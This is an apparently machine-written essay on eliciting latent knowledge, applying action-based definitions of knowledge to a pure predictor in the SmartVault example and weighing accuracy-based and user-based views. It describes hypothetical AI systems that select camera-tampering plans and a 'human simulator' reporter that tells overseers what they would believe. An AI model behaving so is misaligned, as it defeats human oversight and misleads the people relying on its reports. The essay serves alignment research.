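# What a Pure Predictor Knows: Applying Action-Based Definitions of Knowledge to Systems That Only Predict

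## The predictor, the hidden fact and the definition of knowledge by action

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. A machine-learning model can work out a good deal about the world while producing its output, but the output may show only part of it. The problem is how to train the model to report the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their main example is a model that only forecasts what a camera will show, and they write that such a model can "know" things that never appear on camera. Much of the problem depends on what "know" means, and they do not claim to have a formal definition of it.

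Under action-based definitions of knowledge, a system knows a fact when the fact shapes what the system does in pursuit of its goals. These definitions work well enough for a robot or an animal, but they are harder to apply to a model that only forecasts. Such a model does nothing in the usual sense and has no evident goal, so it is not obvious that the definitions apply to it at all.

### The SmartVault

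Christiano and colleagues imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators because the useful combinations are too complicated, so an AI system made of several parts operates them.

The predictor takes in the camera frames so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. People rate forecast videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A separate search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor (by brute force, in the simplest version) and executes the one whose forecast video gets the best rating.

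The predictor therefore receives actions as input, but it is still a pure predictor, a model that outputs only forecasts of future observations and chooses no actions in the world. The search chooses the actions, and the preference for a safe diamond comes from the human ratings.

Many of the candidate sequences are too intricate for a person to follow. The search could select one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or one that makes the camera go on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. The camera case is an example of sensor tampering, which means making a sensor show something other than what is happening. The video looks perfect and earns a high rating. Whether the diamond is really in the room is then a hidden fact (Z), one that the observations do not show directly. Extra cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible but do not want to depend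 on them. A set of cameras that is sufficient today may not be sufficient against a more sophisticated plan, and the owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

Training shapes the predictor by lowering a number, the loss, which here measures how badly a forecast fits what the camera then showed. The simplest version is surprise in bits. If the model gave probability *p* to the frame that appeared, its loss is

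loss = −log₂ *p*

A model that gave a 90% probability to a frame showing the diamond loses about 0.15 bits when that frame appears, and a model that gave it 10% loses about 3.3 bits. The formula for the loss depends on the probability given to the frame, not on where the diamond is. If tampering puts a picture of the diamond on the screen, a model that gave that picture 90% still loses only about 0.15 bits, whether or not the diamond has been stolen.

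For a worked-out case Christiano and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a kind of model that summarises a situation in a list of numbers, the latent vector, and generates observations from that list. The model forms one probability distribution over latent vectors from the earlier frames and the proposed action, and another once it has the later frames as well. Writing *v* for the latent vector, the loss is

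loss = KL( *p*(*v* | before, action), *p*(*v* | before, action, after) ) − log *p*(after | *v*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, the one the model predicted and the one it inferred afterwards. The loss rises with this divergence, and the logarithm term raises it further when the model generates the later frames poorly. The sum replaces the plain surprise above, which is hard to compute directly. This approach is useful here because it gives a definite place, the latent vector, to look for information about the room.

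Christiano and colleagues infer from the predictor's success that it "knows" about the tampering. Without that knowledge, they write, it "couldn't have accurately predicted what the camera would show" once the camera had stopped showing the room. The argument has some force when the action sequence is complicated and the forecast detailed, because the forecast's accuracy needs an explanation and the tampering is part of it. But inferring knowledge from output requires some account of what knowledge is. Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria instead of a formal definition, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, notes the missing definition and adds that the predictor is a black box, and that we know only that it predicts its observations well.

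### Two reporters with the same score

As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues propose giving the model a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in human language by reading the predictor's internal computation. If the owner could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, the search could discard every plan for which the answer was no, without anyone needing to understand how the tampering worked.

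The reporter needs training too, and people can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The obvious plan is to train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see any tampering, and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones. To show how this plan can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Some variables are high-level, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and others are low-level, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the early video and the action, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the later video. If it predicts a picture of a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, that distribution must reflect the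 tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one.

A reporter could then answer questions in either of two ways. The direct translator answers from what the predictor has inferred about the world. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the action sequence and the predicted video. It infers what a person would believe after seeing them and gives that as its answer.

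When people label the training cases correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and so have the same loss. A single labelling mistake gives the human simulator a lower loss, because the simulator reproduces the mistake.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers in cases that people misread, and Christiano and colleagues give a numerical example. Some action sequences have a feature that looks harmless, perhaps repeated access to one location in memory, but helps to corrupt the camera. Given this feature, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber, so the diamond will appear safe about half the time. A person who does not understand the feature thinks each of these events has a 1% chance, so when shown a video of a safe diamond, that person considers the two explanations equally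 likely. The direct translator therefore reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of a successful defence, while the human simulator reports 25% for each. An owner who relied on the simulator would believe that the plan protects the diamond a quarter of the time, when it almost never does.

How to train for the direct translator was an open problem in the 2021 report. Early the next year, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded a total of $274,000. The problem also assumes that the predictor has knowledge to translate. A direct translator is supposed to pass on that knowledge, so judging whether it has succeeded requires a definition of knowing.

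### Knowledge as what guides action

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, had been working on that question some months earlier, in a sequence of posts on what it means for knowledge to accumulate in a physical system. He wanted a definition in terms of physics that would let anyone test the claim that knowledge is building up in a particular region of a closed system.

His reason was practical. In the discussion under *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the post that opens the sequence, he gives the example of his robot vacuum cleaner. He might want to switch it off if it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, but he would worry less if it had only stored some videos of people, even though the videos might contain all the data needed to build that understanding. He wants "knowledge" to mean information that is ready for action. A deceptive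 system might answer questions or place bets falsely, so he would like to detect its knowledge by looking inside it instead of asking it.

Information alone does not draw this line. Flint had already found that raw sensor recordings do as well as useful models, or better, on mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing narrows down the state of another. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) turns instead to an account based on use, in which knowledge is what precipitates effective, goal-directed action. Under what we will call the action-guidance definition, a system knows a fact when that fact shapes its effective, goal-directed action.

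He begins with a computer that has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power to transmit only once. It scans the sky on certain radio frequencies and combines many noisy readings into an estimate of the satellite's position. At the start it has no information about where the satellite is, and its expected performance is about the same wherever the satellite is, so a graph of performance against true position is nearly flat. As readings come in, the computer's internal state changes so that it will do well if the satellite is where the estimate puts it and badly if it is anywhere else, and the graph develops a peak. Just before transmission, success depends almost entirely on the satellite's actual position.

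In this example, knowledge makes the system more dependent on the world being a particular way, rather than more flexible, and Flint thinks this is true in general. Someone who grew up without technology and then learns to use a search engine does better in the world as it is, but would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers. Flint suggests that acquiring knowledge means gradually committing to more and more specific possibilities.

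We can test the idea with two go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the coming turn and plans its steering accordingly. If we freeze the world as this kart enters a right turn, replace the turn with a left one, and let the world run on, the kart handles the left turn worse than if it had approached it normally. It has partly committed to going right and needs several more observations to register the change. The other kart drives straight ahead until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. If we replace its right turn with a left one, it does exactly what it would have done if the turn had always been a left.

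From this comes what Flint describes as kidnapping the agent; the plainer name here will be the swap test. Put a system in one environment. At a chosen time, move it to another. Compare how well it does there with how well it would have done had it been there from the start. Repeat this for many environments similar to the original. The extent to which the moved system does systematically worse is the extent to which it had accumulated knowledge of the original environment. Flint states the test in words, but if "systematically worse" means worse on average, it comes to

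knowledge of *e* at time *t* = average over *e*′ of [ *S*(*e*′) − *M*(*e* → *e*′, *t*) ]

where *S*(*e*′) is the system's performance in environment *e*′ when it starts there, and *M*(*e* → *e*′, *t*) is its performance there after a move from *e* at time *t*. Suppose the planning kart normally scores 10 on a left turn and 6 after the swap, while the bumping kart scores 3 either way. The planning kart gets a knowledge score of 4 and the bumping kart gets 0. The test rewards no one for driving well as such; it registers how far the driving had come to depend on the course.

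Flint adds one more kart, which also drives by bumping into walls but records the readings of many sensors on a hard drive. It holds more information about the course than the planning kart, but it never uses the recordings to drive. The swap therefore doesn't make its driving worse, and by the test it has no knowledge from the recordings. Flint counts this as a success because the recordings were a counterexample to his earlier definition.

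The swap test is still rough as a definition. A kart that picked up a puncture on the original course would also do worse after the move, without having learned anything. A kart with a firm but false estimate of the original turn could show a gap too, because the test detects commitment to an estimate, whether or not it is correct. The requirement that action be effective has to exclude such cases, which means checking that the system also does well where it already is. Flint stops short of endorsing the definition because it does not count an accurate map that nobody uses as knowledge, and in the literature review that closes the sequence he says he remains unsatisfied with all four accounts he tried. The idea has an earlier version in philosophy, called success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) traces it to Frank Ramsey's suggestion in 1927 that a chicken's behaviour amounts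 to a belief that caterpillars are poisonous if the behaviour is useful exactly when they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended this suggestion to beliefs in general in 1990.

### A definition that needs an agent

Both of Flint's main examples come with a task. The computer has to reach the satellite and the kart has to get round the course, so it makes sense to compare how well each one does before and after a swap. The SmartVault's predictor has no such task. Its forecasts don't open doors or move cameras, and if the search procedure were disconnected, it could keep forecasting indefinitely without changing anything in the vault. It also has no goal in the ordinary sense, since it forecasts a theft as readily as a quiet night. Lowering its loss during training was the engineers' aim, and the finished model can run without anyone computing a loss.

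The definition does apply to the vault as a whole, which has actuators and, through the human ratings, something like a purpose. That isn't enough, because Christiano and colleagues attribute the knowledge to the predictor and want the reporter to look for it there. They also chose a forecasting model as the simplest case of their problem, and they think the problem applies with almost no changes to agents that learn from reward. A definition based on action is harder to apply to the forecaster than to those agents.

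There are three ways to respond. On the accuracy view, low prediction loss replaces the missing goal, so the predictor knows whatever it uses to forecast its observations. On the user view, a predictor has no goals, and the knowledge belongs to the agent who acts on its predictions. On the tracking view, knowledge is not tied to action. It is a reliable match between an internal state and a fact, whether or not anything uses it.

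We can apply these views to two questions. When the predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond that is no longer in the room, does it know that something has tampered with the camera? And can a predictor have knowledge that improves its forecasts but that a reporter could not report, because it is too diffuse to be held in any single identifiable internal variable?

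## The view that prediction accuracy can serve as the goal

The camera's next frames show how accurate each of the predictor's forecasts was. On the accuracy view, this is enough for the action-guidance definition to apply unchanged, with the forecast as the action and low loss as success.

The idea came up early, in the discussion under Flint's post on knowledge and action. A reader asked whether the definition came down to information that "pays rent", meaning information that changes what one expects to observe. The reply was that it certainly did, but that this left open what "paying rent" looks like at the level of physics and how to measure it in a robot vacuum cleaner whose answers one did not trust.

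A pure predictor is easier to measure than a vacuum cleaner, because forecasts are its only output and the loss already scores them. We can put the loss into the swap test in place of performance:

knowledge of *Z* = average over *z*′ of [ *L*(*z* → *z*′) − *L*(*z*′) ]

Here *z* is the actual value of the hidden fact and *z*′ is another value it could have had. *L*(*z*′) is the predictor's expected loss in a world where *z*′ held from the start. *L*(*z* → *z*′) is its expected loss when it reads an input from a world where *z* holds but its forecast is scored in a world where *z*′ holds. The terms are in the opposite order from the first version of the test because a lower loss means better performance.

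Flint's test requires a standard by which a system can do better or worse, and the system's score must depend on how the world is. The planning go-kart does not want a good lap time, and someone else set the standard of getting round the course well. Low loss may likewise have been only the engineers' aim and not the predictor's, but if a kart can pass the test without wanting anything, it is hard to see why a predictor could not. Whether the predictor itself pursues accuracy is a separate question, and supporters of the user view think it is the one that matters.

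### The evidence that Christiano and colleagues accept

Christiano and colleagues come close to the accuracy view in an appendix to their report, under the heading "What does 'knowledge' mean?". They need the word to state their problem, in which a reporter fails if it gives an answer A when the model unambiguously "knows" that another answer, A′, is better. The appendix lists seven features of a case that together would strongly suggest such knowledge.

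Four of the features make the question fair. It must be about something in the real world, Z, and its wording must be unambiguous. A and A′ must be very different answers. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, although other things may also affect the observations. The AI must understand how people talk about Z well enough to answer correctly wherever people can judge the answer, provided that correct answers lower its loss. "Is the diamond in the room?" meets these conditions fairly easily.

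The accuracy view depends on the other three features, which concern the predictor and its loss. We can call them the relevance, causal and single-case criteria.

The relevance criterion is that the best forecast depends on Z, so that if Z had been different, the losses of the possible forecasts would have been very different too. Tampering with the camera meets this criterion if it changes the picture, though tampering that leaves no trace is a harder case. The thief's date of birth does not meet it, because the predictor would do equally well whatever the date was.

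Under the causal criterion, some feature of the predictor's computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation must cause the lower loss. The second condition is the more restrictive one. For example, a predictor that stored the whole action sequence would have an internal state correlated with any tampering the sequence caused, but the stored copy would not meet the criterion unless it improved the predictions.

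Under the single-case criterion, we take the predictor's actual forecast on one input and compare its loss in the real world, where A′ is the right answer, with its loss in a counterfactual world where A is the better answer. The loss must be significantly lower in the real world, and the feature that correlates with Z must be the reason. A predictor might track tampering well in general and still miss it on a particular input. Its forecast would then have done better in the counterfactual world, and we should not say that it knew.

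Christiano and colleagues do not present any of this as a definition. They say the criteria are not necessary for knowledge and they don't know how to test them in an arbitrary situation. They can also imagine a case that meets all seven conditions even though, intuitively, the model did not really know. Someone would then have to argue whether it did. They do not expect a formal definition until the problem itself is solved.

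They think they can do without one because of how they work. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a situation in which it would produce a model that gives bad answers. The breaker can choose a situation where nobody would dispute that the model knew better. They say every strategy proposed so far fails in some situation of this kind. If a strategy survived until only debatable cases were left, they would regard that as significant progress, and perhaps as good enough for safe use.

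It also helps that they consider only questions that already make sense to people. They imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no notion of a chair. If asked whether this is the chair someone was sitting on a minute ago, the AI should answer yes, because the chair's persistence explains, in human terms, why it looks the same as before. If someone had secretly swapped the chair for a carefully chosen double, yes would be clearly wrong. People can see the difference between these two cases without settling what makes a chair the same chair.

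This is a reasonable way to find faults in training strategies. It is less help to someone who wants to find out whether a particular trained predictor knows about tonight's tampering, because that person can't swap the case for a clearer one. The accuracy view goes further than Christiano and colleagues do. It holds that meeting the relevance, causal and single-case criteria is nearly all there is to knowing for a predictor, and its advantage is that we can quantify these criteria.

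### Frozen shadows

Suppose that tampering occurs in 10% of cases, and that anyone who could follow the whole action sequence could tell which cases those are. Tampering replaces the live camera picture with a doctored one, in which the shadows freeze with probability 0.9. Without tampering, the shadows freeze with probability 0.1, perhaps because the light is steady that day.

One predictor works out from the action sequence whether there will be tampering. It has an internal feature that is on when there will be and off when there won't, and it gives frozen shadows a probability of 90% or 10% accordingly. In either case the likelier outcome happens nine times in ten, so its average loss per forecast is

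−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

Another predictor ignores tampering. The best it can do is to give frozen shadows their overall frequency, which is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, in every case. Its average loss is

−0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.82 log₂ 0.82 ≈ 0.680 bits

Tracking the tampering therefore saves 0.211 bits per forecast, and the relevance criterion is met.

For the causal criterion we have to interfere with the first predictor. We leave its input alone and reverse the feature, so that it is off when there will be tampering and on when there won't. The predictor now gives a probability of 10% to what happens 90% of the time, and its loss rises to

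−0.9 log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.005 bits

That is much worse than ignoring tampering. The rise of 2.54 bits measures how much the predictor had come to rely on the feature.

The swap test gives the same figure. In this test, the predictor reads an action sequence that leads to tampering and makes its forecast of 90%. We then replace the world with one in which nobody touches the camera. The expected loss is 3.005 bits, compared with 0.469 for a predictor that was given the untampered case from the start. The other procedure changes the feature instead of the world, but it also leaves the predictor with a forecast made for the wrong case.

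There is a general reason for the number. The expected loss of any forecast is the part that no forecaster could avoid, here 0.469 bits, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast ones. When the forecast is the one meant for the other case, the divergence is

0.9 log₂ (0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 log₂ (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.54 bits

If the probabilities were less symmetrical, the divergence would depend on the direction of the mistake. Reversing the feature in a tampered vault would then produce the same divergence as a swap from an untampered vault to a tampered one, but not the same as the reverse swap.

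The single-case criterion uses the same figures but also takes into account the sign of the difference between them. When the predictor has correctly inferred tampering, its forecast has an expected loss of 0.469 bits, and would have had one of 3.005 if the camera had been left alone. Suppose instead that the feature comes on by mistake during a harmless sequence. The forecast then has an expected loss of 3.005 bits, and would have had one of 0.469 if there had been tampering. The difference is the same size but has the opposite sign, so the predictor is committed to something false. Checking the sign therefore also handles the case of the kart that held a firm but false estimate of the turn.

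A predictor gains 0.211 bits on average by tracking tampering, but that figure depends on how common tampering is. If tampering occurred in 1% of cases, a predictor that ignored it would lose only about 0.025 bits per forecast, so training would do little to encourage tracking it. A predictor that had learned to track it anyway would still lose 2.54 bits more whenever its feature was reversed, so a predictor can depend heavily on a fact that hardly affects its average score.

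### Why observing the predictor is not enough

Reversing a feature is an invasive procedure, and it would be simpler to use a statistical measure that needs no interference. Conditional mutual information looks suitable. With it, we could ask how much the tampering tells us about the shadows once we already know the predictor's input. In this example the answer is zero. The tampering follows from the action sequence, and the action sequence is part of the input, so anyone who has the input has no uncertainty about tampering left to remove. In symbols, with *X* for the input and *O* for the observed shadows,

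I(*Z*; *O* | *X*) = H(*Z* | *X*) − H(*Z* | *X*, *O*) = 0 − 0 = 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. The result is the same if we use the predictor's internal feature in place of the shadows, since that also follows from the input. What the predictor achieved was to work out a consequence of something it had been given, and a measure that takes all such consequences as known from the start cannot register the achievement.

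The plain mutual information between the feature and the tampering is above zero, but, as with the data-recording kart, it would be equally high if the predictor never used the feature. This measure captures a very permissive notion of representation, which *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several disciplines use the word "representation", classes as the lowest level. At this level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. For example, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

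To tell whether a predictor uses a feature, we have to change the feature and see whether the forecast changes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the standard way to do this. It treats a computation as a set of variables, each with a rule for working it out from others. An intervention overrides one rule and sets the variable by hand. In an interchange intervention, the variable takes the value it would have had on a different input. In the shadow example, we would run the predictor on a sequence that leads to tampering, record the state of the feature, and insert that state partway through a second run on a harmless sequence. A jump in the forecast for frozen shadows from 10% to 90% would show that the predictor was using the feature, and no change would show that the feature was idle. This test also answers the worry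 about the untrustworthy vacuum cleaner, at least for predictors, because it doesn't require asking the system anything.

Harding sets similar requirements for language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A pattern of activity inside a model represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding defines a task as a set of inputs with a measure of how good the outputs are, such as a loss function. The causal criterion combines the requirements of information and use. The single-case criterion needs the possibility of misrepresentation, because a feature can be right about a particular input only if it could have been wrong about it.

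*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises the objection that building the task into the criteria makes the resulting claims less general. We could say only that a model represents a property for a given task, not that it represents the property. Knowledge is not usually tied to one task. Someone who knows that the camera has been tampered with can use the fact to make a forecast, answer a question or decide whether to call the police. Tying claims to a task does no harm as long as a pure predictor only predicts, since that is its only task. But the reporter is supposed to use the predictor's knowledge to answer questions, and the accuracy view gives no assurance that what works for prediction will also work for this second task.

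### Training as the source of a standard

So far we have used low loss as the standard of success for convenience. A critic could pick another standard, such as producing videos that look nice, and reach different conclusions about what the predictor knows. Supporters of the accuracy view need a reason to prefer low loss.

Philosophers have faced the same problem with animals, and one response is teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state is about depends on its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, through natural selection or a similar process. Training with feedback is an obvious candidate for a similar process.

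Shea (2018) works this out in detail in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. He bases the content of internal states on what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and there is a suitable reason why it does so. The reason can be that natural selection favoured the outcome, that the system learned to produce it from feedback, that it helped an organism stay alive, or that someone designed the system to produce it.

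Learning from feedback can determine what a disposition is for, independently of evolution. Shea gives the example of people who learn to press different keys for different pictures because they earn points for doing so. They are now disposed to press the right key because pressing it was rewarded in the past. We can say what this disposition is for without explaining why points motivate them.

He applies the same reasoning to an artificial neural network called ALCOVE, which he supposes has learned to sort objects into two boxes by category. Training changes the connection strengths that lead to mistakes and keeps those that lead to correct sorting. As a result, putting an object of category A into box A becomes a task function of the trained network, even if ALCOVE has no desire to sort and nobody marks its answers after training.

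Training shapes the SmartVault's predictor in the same way, altering the connections that produce poor forecasts and keeping those that produce good ones, over many videos. By Shea's conditions, forecasting what the camera will show looks like a task function, but forecasting nice-looking videos does not, because training did not favour it. Task functions depend on what happened in the past, so the predictor keeps its function after the scoring stops, much as the keys remain the right keys after the last point has been awarded.

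Harding explicitly draws the connection to Shea and observes that task functions are easier to specify for machine-learning models than for living things, because training optimises a stated objective. But many language models are trained on one objective and then tuned on another, and it isn't clear which objective determines the function. A predictor trained only to forecast avoids this problem. If its makers later tuned it to produce videos that viewers liked, it would have two functions, and the accuracy view would no longer provide a single loss for judging what it knew.

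Shea's theory gives this view limited support. It covers the simpler kinds of representation found in perception and the control of movement, and he sets beliefs and desires aside, so a state that meets his conditions need not be knowledge in any fuller sense. His cases also tend to end in an outcome in the world, such as an object in a box or a hand on a target, whereas a forecast changes nothing in the vault. We can treat a match between the forecast and the later frames as the outcome, but this extends his theory to a case he did not design it for.

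Abram Demski argues more briefly for a similar position in *Teleosemantics!*, where he identifies the meaning of a symbol with what it has been optimised to reflect accurately. One reason is that mutual information is symmetrical. A map carries exactly as much information about a coastline as the coastline carries about the map, yet the map is about the coastline and not the other way round. Demski's explanation is that someone adjusted the map to fit the coast. Another reason is that beliefs can be false. A blindfolded man who thinks he is in London when he is in Paris may have a detailed mental map of his surroundings that is wrong throughout. The map fits London far better than Paris, but it is still a mistaken map of where he is.

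The forecast fits this account well, since training adjusted the forecasts to match the videos and not the reverse. The internal features fit it less well, because training scored only the final forecast and never compared the tampering feature with the tampering, so the feature improved only to the extent that this helped the forecast. On a strict reading of Demski's definition, the forecast is a claim about what the camera will show, and something else has to connect the feature to the vault. Demski suggests that for eliciting latent knowledge, we may care about the raw information in the system and not its purpose, which is closer to the tracking view.

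Shea and Demski also disagree about whether what a system represents depends on its history. Philosophers have long used the example of the swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning happens to assemble in a swamp. Shea accepts that the copy represents nothing at first and acquires contents only as it begins to learn and to keep itself alive. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski is willing to give the swampman's thoughts meaning at once, because they are still best understood as optimised to match the world, just as a grandmaster's moves are best explained by a wish to win. On Shea's account, a predictor whose weights came together by chance would have no task function until it had begun to learn, while on Demski's it could know as much as a trained one. The accuracy view is compatible with either position, because every real predictor has been trained.

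### Compression artefacts and other trivia

Many things lower a predictor's loss, and all of them seem to count as knowledge. For example, security cameras compress their video, which leaves blocky patterns around moving edges. A predictor that has to forecast exact frames will learn where these blocks appear. By the causal criterion, it then knows about the compression settings, the flicker of the lamps and a speck of dirt on the lens. A critic might say that this definition is too broad to describe knowledge.

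The best response is to accept the result. The compression settings are a real fact about the recording, and a video engineer who could predict the blocks as reliably would know something about those settings. People also know countless trivial things. In the SmartVault case, the conditions on the question exclude facts nobody cares about, because the owner will ask about the diamond, not the blocks.

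The causal criterion for knowledge requires that a quantity both affect the loss and correlate with a fact. Large networks contain quantities that keep the arithmetic within a workable range. Interfering with one of these might ruin the forecasts, but if that quantity does not correlate with anything outside the network, it is not knowledge.

Part of the objection still holds. The loss measures how much a fact affects the picture, which has little to do with how much the fact matters to the owner. Blocky patterns appear in every frame, while tampering is rare and may show only in the shadows. A predictor of limited size could therefore use most of its capacity on the blocks and none on the tampering. The accuracy view can still be right about what such a predictor knows, but a low overall loss is then poor evidence that it knows the particular fact we want to ask about.

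A more technical worry is that someone who looks hard enough can find a feature for anything. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025, which covers any network that performs a task and any algorithm for the same task. If the network is large enough and loses almost no information from layer to layer, it carries out the algorithm under some translation of its internal states. The translation can be arbitrarily contrived. An investigator determined to find a tampering variable in the predictor could therefore find one, even if the predictor got its results in a quite different way. In practice the contrived translations were very hard to find, and Sutter and colleagues could not get multi-layered reversible networks to learn them even though they knew the translations existed.

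Geiger and colleagues accept that such a translation shows that the network carries out the algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that it explains much. A good explanation should help to predict what the network will do on untried inputs. An investigator would therefore find the predictor's feature using one set of action sequences and then test it on others, preferably ones that tamper with the camera by a different method. If reversing the feature changes the forecasts in the same way on the new sequences, the feature probably belongs to the predictor, since a contrived translation would probably fail this test. Christiano and colleagues do not explain the word "robustly" in the causal criterion, and this test gives it some meaning.

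### Tracking tampering or something that goes with it

The harder objection is that the feature may represent something other than tampering. Suppose that every action sequence that tampers with the camera also writes to a certain location in memory, and that harmless sequences never do. The predictor might have learned to detect the write. Its feature would then be active in exactly the same cases as a feature for tampering, reversing it would worsen prediction by the same 2.54 bits, and the swap test would give the same result. The numbers in the shadow example therefore don't show which of the two the predictor has learned.

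Shea replies with a standard example. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when a small dark thing passes, and the frog snaps at it. The cells correlate with both small dark things and flies. To explain the frog's success by the small dark things, we have to add that they are usually food, but flies explain it without that addition. Shea assigns content by the correlation that explains success directly, without help from a further correlation, so the cells represent something nutritious in flight. Writing to memory is like being small and dark, because it helps the forecast only because it correlates with tampering, which freezes the shadows.

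Shea also offers a rough test, which he describes as evidence and not as a definition. The test is to find the correlation that, if strengthened, would most improve the system's success. Suppose that the write and the tampering differ in 5% of cases, and that the predictor's feature follows the write. If its forecasts are otherwise unchanged, its average loss is 0.95 × 0.469 + 0.05 × 3.005, or about 0.596 bits. Making the feature follow the tampering exactly would reduce the loss to 0.469, while its correlation with the write is already perfect and can't be strengthened. By this test, the feature represents tampering and is wrong in 5% of cases.

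Unfortunately, the same reasoning can be taken a step further. Tampering helps the forecast only because it is correlated with frozen shadows, so the correlation that most directly explains the predictor's success seems to be with the shadows on the screen. The rough test gives the same result, since a feature that matched the shadows in every case could bring the loss almost to zero. The explanation of the frog's success stops at the fly because the frog has to eat the fly. A predictor succeeds by matching the picture, so the explanation of its success may stop at the picture, and the feature would then stand only for "the shadows will probably freeze". If so, the accuracy view implies that the predictor knows about its future observations but not about the vault.

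Shea's treatment of ALCOVE suggests an answer. The network has a middle layer whose units respond to individual objects, and his rough test does not settle whether these units represent the object or its category. He decides by looking at how the network works. It identifies the object first and then looks up the category, so an account that labelled both steps "category" would miss one of them. The predictor may also take more than one step. Suppose that tampering freezes the shadows, removes reflections from the display case and slows the wall clock, and that a single internal feature drives the forecasts of all three. Reversing that feature would change all three forecasts together. We could label it with a list of three effects on the screen, but a more informative description is that the predictor works out whether there will be tampering and then what tampering will do to the picture.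 There is much less reason to prefer this reading in the original example, which involves only the shadows, and there is none if the predictor works out each effect separately.

This reply depends on what makes a good explanation, and not everyone thinks that can settle what a state represents. Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers, argues in a reply to Shea that his account assigns definite contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. She does not see this as a disaster, because she thinks explanations in cognitive science do not strictly need content. Shea insists that the explanatory relations he relies on are objective, though he accepts that they sometimes allow more than one answer. If Egan is right, whether the predictor knows about tampering or about a pattern in the action sequence depends in part on what we want to explain.

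The difference between detecting tampering and detecting the usual write to memory matters to the vault's owner when a new plan tampers with the camera without making that write. A predictor that had learned to look for the write would leave its feature off, forecast moving shadows and incur a high loss. By the single-case criterion, the predictor did not know about the tampering on this input, which is the right result. It still counts as having known on the earlier inputs, which seems fair, since people also learn most facts through signs that could fail them, such as smoke for a fire. But the owner would like to find out which of the two the predictor learned before the new plan runs, and if tampering and the write always occurred together in the training data, the loss can't show this because it was the same either way.

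## The view that a predictor has no goals and its users have the knowledge

Supporters of the user view argue that, by the action-guidance definition, the knowledge belongs to the person who acts on a pure predictor's forecasts and has something to gain or lose. They think of the predictor as being like a barometer. If a walker sees that the pressure is falling and takes a coat, most of us would say that the walker, not the barometer, knows a storm is coming.

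The barometer is also awkward for the accuracy view, because it passes the swap test when accuracy is the standard. If we score its reading of the pressure in one town against the pressure in another, it will usually do worse than a barometer that was in the second town from the start. Shea's theory, which gave the accuracy view its reason for preferring low loss, does not clearly exclude the barometer either, because he lets a function come from design as well as from learning. A supporter of the accuracy view can accept that a barometer knows one small thing. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has to require more for knowledge than good performance by a standard that someone else has set.

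### Standards, pressures and aims

The word "goal" has at least three meanings here, and low loss could be a goal in any of them.

In one sense, low loss is a standard that people apply to a predictor from outside, as when an engineer runs the finished predictor on new videos and computes its loss.

"Goal" can also mean a pressure in training. In this sense, low loss explains why the predictor has its connections, but the predictor need not contain anything that refers to loss.

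A goal can also be an aim that the system pursues, which requires it to select among possible outputs by what they would bring about. A predictor would have low loss as an aim if it evaluated the consequences of each forecast it could give and gave the one that would lead to the lowest loss.

The accuracy view scores the predictor against the standard and uses the training pressure to justify that standard, but it does not claim that the predictor has an aim. Supporters of the user view think that the action-guidance definition requires an aim, and that the standard and the pressure both belong to the engineers.

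Defenders of this view can also argue that the pressure of training does not normally become an aim of the system. The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes this argument about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, which training uses to make some actions more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he imagines a person who trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It does not automatically produce thoughts about the button. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. Turner suggests replacing "reward", which sounds like something pleasant, with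 "cognition-updater".

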